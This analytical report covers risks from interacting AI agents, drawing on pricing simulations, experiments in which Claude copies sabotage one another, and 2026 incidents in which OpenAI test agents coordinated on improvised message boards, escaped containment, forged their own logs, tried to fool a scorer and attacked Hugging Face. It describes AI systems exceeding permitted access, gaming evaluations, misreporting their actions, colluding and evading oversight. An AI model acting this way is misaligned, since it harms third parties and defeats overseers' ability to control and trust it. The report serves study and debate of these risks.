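If all five ask for 4, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 instead, it gets about 5.6 and the others drop to 2.8. If all five ask for 8, each gets 2, the same as if everyone had asked for the minimum. Yet asking for 8 is best for an agent that cares only about its own share, whatever the others do.

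Huang and colleagues compared three prompts, with three repetitions of five rounds each. One prompt put the agent's own output first, one put avoiding overload first, and one did not rank the two goals. The server ended up overloaded under all three, though less so under the second and third. Overload under the first prompt is unsurprising, since the agents did what the prompt and the rules rewarded. It is more interesting that agents told to put the shared limit first still exceeded it, even though they received a report on the overload after every round. Anthropic saw a more extreme version when agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. The agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

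A third simulation models a market with one supplier and one purchaser. The supplier knows its cost, the purchaser knows its budget (the most it can pay), and they have ten rounds to name the same price. Huang and colleagues varied how much the supplier knew about the purchaser, from nothing, through hints that the purchase was urgent, to the budget itself. With a cost of 40 and a budget of 120, a supplier that knew the budget captured 56 per cent of the gain from the deal. That implies a price of about 85, compared with 80 under an even split. With a cost of 70 and a budget of 150, it captured 68 per cent, which implies a price of about 124, compared with 110 under an even split.

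A human supplier who had seen the buyer's budget would probably also raise the price, and the supplier's owner would want an agent to do the same. The more surprising claim is that talks almost always collapsed in one condition where the supplier knew the purchase was urgent but didn't know the budget. But each group had only three runs, and Huang and colleagues concede in a caption that their data do not establish which group of runs belongs to which condition. The test also had only one buyer and one seller, so the buyer could not go elsewhere, which is a buyer's main protection in most markets.

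### Claude agents that attacked one another

In August 2026 Anthropic published another experiment in the same post as the pricing game. Its researchers told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language (Go, Rust or TypeScript), so at most one could succeed. At the start, none of the copies knew that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model they tested.

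With every model, the agents soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage one another. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent usually locked the others out or the conflict never ended, while with Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce. Agents that reached a truce often removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to decide.

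The 98 per cent figure counts episodes only by how they ended, which makes it less reassuring. It includes some in which a Mythos 5 agent first shut the others out and later let them back in. In several episodes, the agents settled the conflict with a speed contest between the languages without consulting their users, and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions.

Press coverage left out most of this detail. TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* described "a battle for the survival of the fittest". It mentioned that agents sometimes asked for human help, but not that almost every Mythos 5 episode ended in a truce.

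Anthropic also ran an experiment with a better comparison, a single agent given all the facts. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each deciding fact. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models between 17 and 36 per cent. The single agent was right nearly every time. The agents could therefore solve the problem, and groups failed because of how they shared and weighed information. This is miscoordination in the strict sense, and Mythos 5's higher score fits the expectation that better models will reduce it.

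### The lesson of the signing chimpanzees

The main objection to this kind of research comes from *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute. The paper criticises research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that people do not want. Most of the studies it discusses tested one model at a time. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and many researchers thought they were close to talking with animals. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped for the same from his own chimpanzee, Nim, but when he reviewed the recordings systematically, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

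Summerfield and colleagues see four similar weaknesses in the scheming literature. Researchers rely on striking anecdotes without saying how often the behaviour occurs. They leave out control conditions. They do not define in advance what would count as evidence, so a scenario can steer a model towards bad behaviour that the researchers then report as the model's own tendency. They also describe outputs in terms of human motives, such as "pretending" or being "willing" to do harm. For example, a model told both to finish a task and to shut down may waver between the two, and researchers may report this as resistance to shutdown. The same model might waver just as much, without alarming anyone, between two desserts if the prompt told it to recommend one but said the other was better.

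They do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. They want better evidence because they take the danger seriously.

### Which results hold up

The pricing result of Fish and colleagues is the best supported. It rests on measured prices, calculated benchmarks and 42 runs, and the restarts tested whether the agents' notes mattered instead of taking them at face value. The prompt asked for long-run profit, as a real shop would, so it was not leading. However, the result does not show that language-model sellers collude in general, because sellers in the second design of Bichler and colleagues competed. The group-decision experiment is also well supported, because it included the control that Summerfield and colleagues ask for, a single agent with all the facts.

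The evidence from the fight between the Claude agents holds up in part. It comes from 120 episodes per model, so it is more than an anecdote. The objection to human terms applies to the label "paranoid" but not to the finding that agents disabled accounts, which doesn't depend on their motives. The weak point is the scenario, which made success for everyone impossible, concealed the other agents and gave each agent the power to lock the others out. Anthropic reports no episodes in which the agents had compatible tasks or knew about one another from the start, so it is unclear how much of the sabotage came from the conflicting goals and how much from the concealment. The differences between models are more reliable evidence because every model faced the same situation.

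The critique applies most strongly to the 15 simulations. In one of them, three agents queue for a cheap computer, and Huang and colleagues record a failure if two of them help each other to the front and shut out the third. But under the simulation's rules, none of the three could have afforded to finish in an ordinary queue, so the alliance completed two jobs that would otherwise have gone unfinished. In another, a warehouse agent with nothing to pack counts as breaking its role if it helps a slower colleague fetch items, although its instructions do not forbid this and many managers would welcome it.

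A simulation in which one drone reported the values of locations to another is harder to judge. Of the first drone's 128 reports, 72 were false, but some of these could be mistakes, because there was no comparison in which it had nothing to gain. Yet in the example that Huang and colleagues print, the first drone understated the best location's value in every round and then took that location itself, which is hard to explain by chance. The server experiment also remains evidence that a polite instruction may not be enough to protect a shared resource, but three repetitions are too few to show much about the size of the effect.

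### Finding failures and counting them

People who run staged tests can reply that the tests are meant to find failures early, not to measure how common they are. Anthropic argues that people will learn what makes interactions between agents go well either deliberately and soon, or by default once those interactions are everywhere. An engineer who learns that agents will lock each other out of a machine can restrict their permissions without knowing how often this would have happened. Artificial scenarios can serve that purpose, as they do in car crash tests.

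Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes can point to worst cases, and that early publication is sometimes right when models change every few months. But they insist that even a worst case must be shown more than once. A tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may have cheated or made a mistake, and one call is not enough to tell. The researchers also reject the idea that high stakes justify a lower standard of evidence, because work that turns out to be wrong damages the whole field's credibility.

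The reply is a good defence of running the tests, but it gives no support to forecasts based on them. A rough forecast of destructive conflicts between agents would be

conflicts per year = N × q × f

where N is the number of times agents work on the same system in a year, q is the share of those cases in which their instructions are incompatible, and f is the share of incompatible cases that turn destructive. The Claude experiment is evidence about f, in a scenario that probably pushed it up. It says nothing about q, because the researchers set q to 1. Suppose that N is 10 million and f is a half. If one case in a thousand involves incompatible instructions, there will be 5,000 destructive conflicts a year, and if one in a million does, there will be five. Someone who expects serious harm soon and someone who doesn't can both accept everything Anthropic found.

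This is the problem of external validity, the degree to which an experimental result holds outside the experiment. Laboratory results can also understate the risks. Most of the experiments ran for hours or for a few hundred rounds, and even the largest groups that Anthropic set to work on a computer game had only 80 agents. Some failures may need more time or more agents to appear.

### What would make an experiment convincing

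A stronger version of the Claude experiment would add three control conditions: one in which the three agents have compatible tasks, one in which they know about one another from the start, and one in which a single agent works alone while a simple script undoes its changes. The last would apply Hammond and colleagues' test of whether a risk comes from interaction. If the lone agent attacked the script just as aggressively, the problem would lie in how a single agent deals with obstacles. Researchers should also mix models from different companies, because copies of one model behave very similarly. When Anthropic had 30 agents start work on a computer game simultaneously, 18 of them picked the same name for their branch of the code. Anthropic expects more variety in real use.

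Researchers also need to vary the prompts, including versions that give the same conflict a harmless cover story, and to run each version enough times. In the small pricing test by Huang and colleagues, one prompt led to collusion 20 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent. If those were the true rates, a researcher would need about 23 runs of each prompt, not five, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

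Realistic stakes are harder to arrange. Sabotage would need to have consequences, agents would need to have only the permissions a sensible company would grant, and a manager would need to answer when an agent asked for help. The scenario should also be hard to distinguish from ordinary work. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which models were good at telling transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations, but they warn against concluding from this that a model "knows" when someone is testing it. Still, if models can pick up such cues, they may behave better or worse in an obviously artificial scenario than in real use.

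The last requirement is to check experimental results against real deployments. For pricing this is already possible in principle, since Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. Economists could compare fares before and after adoption on routes with and without competitors, much as Assad and colleagues did with German petrol stations. For conflicts between agents, researchers would need records of how often agents with incompatible instructions meet and what they do next. Anthropic says that behaviour in real deployment inspired its test, but does not say in the post how often that behaviour occurs. Outsiders cannot work it out, because the records belong to the companies that build and run the agents.

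## Incidents in 2026 and the two ways of reading them

In 2026 outsiders began to see how AI agents interact outside staged tests. The first large record came from Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents that opened in January. Agents there seemed to discover consciousness, start religions and declare hostility to humanity, and the story spread worldwide.

Much of this came from people. The site let any human with an API key, a kind of password for software, post as any registered agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site.

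Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked for signs of human prompting in the timing of 91,792 posts. The agents' software activated them at regular intervals, so they posted in a steady rhythm unless a human prompt disturbed it. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4 and 4 hours give 0, while gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours give more than 1. By this measure, Li classed 54.8 per cent of active agents as human-influenced and 15.3 per cent as autonomous. Of six viral episodes, three began with accounts whose timing suggested a human, one with an account whose pattern was mixed, and two with accounts that had posted too little to classify. None clearly began with an autonomous agent, though people may not have started all six.

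The agents on Moltbook also barely adapted to the replies they got, and none had lasting influence, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). Moltbook therefore gives little reason for alarm, but it is weak evidence that interacting agents are safe, because its agents, unlike those in that summer's incidents, had no common task and little to gain from working together.

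### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

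Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat, and some found a way to leave messages for others.

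On the evening of 8 July, one agent posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all were copies of one research model that OpenAI never intended to release. About 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for this test.

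Within hours, the agents had a general way to produce the correct answer to any task without doing the task. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got their answers. They spent the next days looking for ways to fool that scorer, and attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. They could have submitted their answers on the first night and received full marks.

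The agents got past the barriers meant to keep them off the internet, and many tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those they had. All the false entries they found were small, obvious trials, but better forgeries would have been harder to spot.

The group was partly organised. One agent near the end of its run passed its notes to another that had the same task and a much larger budget, and the second agent then handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents claimed ownership of shared resources, asked one another to wait, and vetoed plans. This often worked, but one agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.

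### The agents' stated reasons

Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, using the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. Most gave several reasons for joining. Information about the scorer was mentioned by 97 agents, and task solutions or records of earlier attempts by 89. Two thirds mentioned getting shared infrastructure or credentials, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers.

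An AI model did this sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it closely. It is also uncertain whether the written reasons caused the behaviour. Fish and colleagues tested this for their pricing agents, but nobody has done so for the Hugging Face agents.

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but this seldom stopped them. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack took part. A few agents declined to join, and one vetoed a plan to email a real person from a compromised system because it considered this manipulative. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

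### How much of it came from interaction

Under Hammond and colleagues' rule, the attack counts as an agent-interaction risk only if a single agent could not have done much the same damage in much the same way. A serious case from the UK AI Security Institute fails this test because one agent carried it out. According to Techdirt, an agent in one of the institute's security evaluations invented several human identities to get malicious code into a public software project.

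In the Hugging Face case, the agents needed a group to study the scorer but not to get out. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes two agents that separately broke through one layer of containment on 9 July. The scorer, however, ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so an agent working alone could not have learned anything from it. On the message board, agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for trials whose results only others would see, and some lost their own runs that way. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running single agent probably could not have reached. Their judgement is informed, but they had no single agent with the same total budget for comparison.

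Messages from other agents also changed what individual agents did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused after noting in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

The rush to join is harder to interpret. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one agent confirmed that it had got in. The agents may have persuaded one another, or they may each have made the same choice on hearing the same news, since nearly all were copies of one model in nearly the same situation. Either way, this is collusion in Hammond and colleagues' sense, because the agents cooperated where OpenAI wanted them separate.

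### Six days on site

The investigation had narrow limits, which its three authors describe at length. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the data came from its last week. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. They say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

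Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read them. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they say they could not have ruled out deliberate deception. They could not run the main model because OpenAI had shut it down.

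The coverage of that week is good. The investigators picked 100 messages at random, tried to find the author of each, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. The bigger gap is outside the board, because OpenAI chose the transcripts by searching for agents that had used it or taken part in the intrusion. The transcripts contain almost nothing about the other agents. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the low end of "tens of thousands", about 6 per cent found the board. It is unknown whether the other 94 per cent would have joined in or had turned away from cheating long before.

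The agreement with OpenAI also excluded some of the most important questions here, including whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and how it arose in training.

### A German wiki

In September, researchers from outside the company, led by the Nightingale Collective, reported that agents had been using DSEwiki, an old German site for software developers, as a message board. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade before roughly 17,000 posts arrived. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) puts the total at 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 names. The number of agents is uncertain because they chose their own names and one agent could use several.

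The posts contained test answers and discussion of ways around OpenAI's restrictions. The programmer Simon Willison set out the dates on his blog. The first posts appeared on 24 May, and a human moderator removed them as spam on 2 June. In the week from 16 June, agents made about 13,000 edits and tried to keep their pages up as the moderator deleted them. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst at the start of July. Techdirt adds that agents at one point posed as one of the site's administrators.

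OpenAI had known about this for some time. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that the company had failed to disclose it, and OpenAI acknowledged this the day after the researchers published. Volunteers then searched for more cases, and within days Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 other websites.

The wiki incident caused far less harm than the attack on Hugging Face. A moderator lost some hours, and a nearly abandoned site filled with junk. The incident matters because it shows a similar pattern in a different place. Agents again found a shared space and used it to trade answers.

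### Cotra's reading

Cotra had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had launched several helpers. She had also assumed that they went to Hugging Face to steal answers, and that reports of agents "leaving notes" for each other were probably garbled. She was wrong on all of these points. She also had not expected agents to risk their own tasks for the group or to go to such lengths to alter their records. She wrote that, to her, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", starting from the cheating known six months earlier.

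Cotra is comparing distances, not giving a probability. The scale runs from a single agent that edits a test so that its own code will pass to a group of agents that takes control of its developer and then of much else. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra*, she explained why the July agents seemed so far along. Earlier cheating played out over minutes or hours, while these agents pursued projects for days. They collected access and tools that might be useful later, without a definite plan for them. They also took risks for one another, which made the research on the scorer possible.

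Researchers have no agreed way to measure such a distance, and the remaining half may contain the hardest parts. The July agents ran entirely on computers that OpenAI paid for. Early on 12 July, a large share of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, probably because some external process ended their runs. The attack then faded. A takeover would require agents that can survive such a shutdown. Cotra thinks agents that can set up a hidden operation of their own inside an AI company are probably only months away.

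She acknowledges as a mitigating factor that the agents almost entirely ignored humans and tried to fool a scorer, hardly ever a person. But she thinks this could easily change, because the agents took their plans from a paper that described an automated check, and the same models can discuss human feelings at length when they run as chatbots. If the paper had described human reviewers, she expects the agents would have planned just as elaborately to deceive them. In one case that supports her view, an agent inside Hugging Face's systems gave a malicious change an innocent description, presumably because a person might look at it. Still, nobody has tested her prediction about human reviewers.

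### The case for negligence

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thinks the headlines misrepresented the incident. She says that OpenAI neglected "very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented it, and that talk of autonomy or intent suits the company because it removes the blame and makes the product look unstoppable. Misra and Guerrero-Saade broadly agree.

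OpenAI's own chronology gives them a good deal of support:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using such a board. They decided that it did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. They repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July.
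- OpenAI already had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. It says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.
- OpenAI detected the activity that led it to the intrusion only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced a break-in by an unknown attacker.

A company that had acted on any of the first three would probably have avoided the July attack. It is less certain that basic precautions would have prevented everything, because the agents used several previously unknown flaws in other companies' software. Ordinary precautions don't remove such flaws, though they limit what an intruder can reach. OpenAI's negligence also explains how the agents got out better than it explains how they got into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had not switched off its defences for a test, yet the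 agents ran commands on 41 of its production servers.

Khlaaf's point about motive is a fair warning about OpenAI's own descriptions. It applies less to Wijk and colleagues, who were not paid and describe much the same behaviour, though from records that OpenAI supplied. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI also concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, so it did not blame only its models.

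### Whether training rewarded collaboration

Misra said that the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it. If he is right, the message board looks more like a habit OpenAI accidentally trained into the agents than a spontaneous conspiracy. Wijk and colleagues could not settle this. An OpenAI researcher told them that agents had learned to collaborate "in certain cases", but investigating this was outside their remit.

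OpenAI says in its technical report that the main model was "trained to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration". In some training tasks, agents could divide up work through an official tool and benefited from doing so. In rare cases, agents without the tool found other ways to contact each other. OpenAI says that training then reinforced this behaviour and probably made agents more likely to think of a message board in July. Over one training run that helped produce the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Training also rewarded some cheating and some probing of systems outside the task.

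So Misra was largely right about communication. OpenAI has not isolated the cause, which would require running the same test on a second model trained the same way but without rewards for collaborating. But the sequence OpenAI describes is plausible, and OpenAI has the most to lose by admitting it.

Misra's claim that the agents did "exactly" what they were trained to do does not follow. Their instructions were to use only the designated flaw, and their reasoning shows that they had registered this. Cotra told Dwarkesh Patel that training may have rewarded the individual behaviors but cannot have rewarded the whole plan, since no training run included a five-day campaign against another company. The agents combined behaviors that had been rewarded separately into a new plan.

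Both camps can use this finding. People who see negligence can point to a fault that developers can fix by no longer rewarding improvised channels. People who share Cotra's worry can point out that training produced a dangerous tendency nobody intended, and that the developer took more than two months to grasp what had happened. The camps disagree about how reliably developers will catch the next such tendency.

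### The word "rogue"

The argument about "rogue" agents treats several separate claims as one. The agents plainly acted outside their permission and, as far as anyone can judge from the reasoning they produced, against their instructions. But there is little sign that they had adopted a purpose unrelated to the test. Nearly all of those in the sample were looking for information that would help them pass it.

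The trials in which agents risked their own runs are the best evidence for something more. Many of those agents had reason to think they would fail anyway, because they had already seen an answer they were not supposed to have and expected the scorer to notice. One with a large budget left reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" before agreeing to end its run. Patel suggested that training with shared rewards might explain such behaviour. Cotra replied that the behaviour had limits, since agents accepted a loss if it would help the others a lot but often refused if it would help only a little. Neither explanation requires a hidden agenda, but the behaviour could still cause harm.

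Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Suhendra, who studies computer science at Oxford, go further and argue that the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself. Such a system would have to be generally intelligent yet unable to see when carrying out a command literally has become absurd. A truly general intelligence, they argue, would stop and ask whether the plan still made sense. They describe language models as "plot extenders" that continue a course of events but cannot step outside it, and they see apparent rebellion as "the boundaries of AI's generality".

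This reading fits some of the record surprisingly well. Agents kept up a large criminal operation for days to protect answers that would have been accepted on the first night. Almost none considered asking a human whether the task was broken. One agent noted in its reasoning that it had drifted from the original exercise into work for the swarm.

Other parts fit Archer and Suhendra's argument less well, since some agents stopped, called the attack unethical and left. Archer and Suhendra could answer that a refusal is another familiar plot, but then it is unclear what behaviour would count against them. Their argument also matters less for safety than it first seems to, because Hugging Face had to deal with the same intruders whether the agents failed to question the plan or questioned it and went on. If anything, capable systems that cannot tell when a plan has become senseless are a reason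 for more caution.

Techdirt's more practical complaint is that a headline about rogue machines draws attention away from the people who set up the test, ignored the alerts and kept quiet about the wiki. That is a good reason to avoid the word "rogue", but it doesn't suggest that the next group of agents will do less damage.

### What would separate the readings

The two sides have not published directly comparable predictions, but their views imply rough ones. People who blame negligence should expect incidents to become rare once companies monitor their tests and keep agents apart, while those who share Cotra's view should expect a temporary decline at most, because stronger models will find ways around stronger barriers.

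| What happens next | If negligence was the main cause | If Cotra is right |
|---|---|---|
| Companies monitor and isolate all tests | Incidents become rare and stay rare | Incidents return with more capable models |
| Developers stop rewarding improvised communication | Agents stop building message boards | Some agents still build them when they are stuck |
| Agents learn that humans will review their records | Little changes, or behaviour improves | Agents try to deceive the reviewers |
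| Agents face impossible tasks unrelated to hacking | Trouble appears mainly where training or safeguards were faulty | Similar cheating appears in many kinds of work |

Some evidence already bears on the last row. The improvised boards began in May, during training, when agents lacked files they needed for ordinary tasks, one involving a spreadsheet and another a protein database. So the trouble also arose outside tests in which agents are told to hack. But the same company had trained all these agents, with some of the same faults, so one would also expect this on the negligence reading. Cotra said the obvious experiment was to rerun the July set-up with different impossible tasks, but she and her colleagues could not do it without the main model.

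The best evidence for the reassuring side comes from experiments that OpenAI ran afterwards. OpenAI found that giving a model the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's users get could reduce its tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that the July agents were much more dangerous than agents in ordinary use. However, OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary and does not say whether the agents in them could encounter other agents.

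That omission matters, because a group needs only one member to open a channel. Suppose that each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so (an invented figure). On average 20 will succeed, and it is practically certain that at least one does. Cut each agent's chance by a factor of 100 and the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^20,000 ≈ 18 per cent

The improvement is large, but for the group it is about fivefold, not a hundredfold. The calculation assumes that the agents are independent. Copies of one model are not, so the true figure could be lower for a single run. It would still be a mistake to treat the result for one agent as the result for a group. A proper test would run many safeguarded agents with access to some shared surface, and count how often a board appears and how many agents join it.

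### What the incidents leave open

By the definition used for the rest of the dispute, large-scale cooperation among agents against their developer's wishes stopped being hypothetical in the summer of 2026. Until then, a sceptic could say that this kind of collusion existed only in arguments and staged scenarios. The July agents were taking a test, but nobody designed the test to make them cooperate, and the company they broke into was real. The same is not true of every agent-interaction risk. For example, these incidents are not evidence about whether shopping agents will fix prices.

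How often such incidents happen is still unknown. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that outsiders know about OpenAI's internal failures only because its agents happened to hit another company. The wiki is a partial exception, since researchers found it by looking, but it supports the point that discovery has depended on luck or volunteers. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes people finding further sites within hours of the first report. A rising count of such sites may reflect the number of people searching more than the number of agents misbehaving.

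The known cases also overlap too much to treat as separate pieces of evidence. The agents on the wiki, in the May and June training runs and in the July attack all came from one developer within about two months, and some of the same training faults may lie behind all of them. Counting them as three or four independent warnings would therefore overestimate how common the problem is across the industry. But dismissing them as one company's problem assumes that other developers train their agents differently or would have disclosed similar incidents, and OpenAI itself did not disclose the wiki incident until others had published.

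The damage went beyond the 41 servers. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data, and Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its core clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. Neither company's public account includes an estimate of the losses, but they are far below the billions of dollars that Amodei warned of. Because the agents were not trying to cause harm, the episode is a poor guide to what a deliberate attacker could do with the same tools.

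OpenAI has since promised a framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. A list of incidents would help, but researchers could not calculate an incident rate from it unless developers also published how many agents they ran, for how long, and how many could reach one another.

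## Forecasts and expert surveys of how soon harm could come

Without an incident rate, researchers have to estimate future harm indirectly, either by extending trends in AI capabilities or by asking well-informed people for probabilities. Both methods have produced alarming numbers in 2026, though few are specifically about harm from interacting agents.

### Extending the trend in task length

The best-known trend comes from METR, the nonprofit where Cotra and Wijk work. METR tests models on tasks, mostly in software, and compares the results with how long skilled people take to do them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling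 time of about 3.6 months.

If the doubling continues, the horizon after t months will be

27 × 2^(t/3.6) hours

A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times the current figure. Reaching it would take about 2.63 doublings (log₂ 6.2), or about 9.5 months at 3.6 months per doubling. At that rate, models would succeed at about half of the month-long tasks of this kind by September 2027.

Progress was slower from 2019 through 2025, when horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. At seven months per doubling, the same milestone would take about 18 months to reach and fall in mid-2028. The doubling time would have to lengthen to almost two years to 
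push the milestone more than five years away, outside the near term as defined here.

An error in the starting figure would have a limited effect on the forecast. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applied to the new figure, the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the faster rate, that would move the forecast date for the month-long task by only about four months in either direction. It would be more serious if the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on easier ones, because that could distort the doubling time itself. ErnestScribbler could not test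 for this without more data from METR.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether multiplying task length by the same factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The finding casts doubt mainly on the early part of the trend, because the best models had passed the 30-minute mark by early 2025, and outside the 2-to-30-minute range difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length.

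### Tasks without a clear right answer

A larger doubt is that the trend may not apply to most kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields, so developers can train a model by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of tasks may not have sped up as much.

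METR's own tests support the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

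Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based estimates of AI capability with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal AI use. He looks at the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time, a stricter test than METR's usual 50 per cent. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, he estimates this length at 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. His ratios imply about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Part of the gap arises because the best models may not be the ones OpenAI or Google was using. When Naam compares the same models, the benchmark-based figures are still 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

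A gap of this size would delay the month-long task less than it seems to, because going from 12 minutes to 167 hours takes 9.7 doublings, or just under three years at 3.6 months each. The delay would be much longer only if real-world horizons also grow more slowly, and Naam argues that they do. OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months at one company is a short record, and Naam discusses the objections that Anthropic may be well ahead and that some internal tasks may have been impossible. But if he is right about the growth rate, METR's trend is a poor guide to when agents will manage long, messy projects.

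### From long tasks to damage

Even a perfect forecast of time horizons would not predict harm. A model that can do a month of programming may have no access to anything valuable, no instructions or tendency to attack, and no contact with other agents. Its owner may also notice and stop it. The trend does not measure any of these conditions.

Harm can also occur before models reach a month-long time horizon. The July agents broke into Hugging Face when the best public models were still far short of that level. A time horizon describes a single model working on a task, so a group that divides the work, as those agents did, could manage longer projects than its members could alone. A group could also manage less than a single agent, as in Anthropic's group decisions, where several agents did worse than one agent with all the facts.

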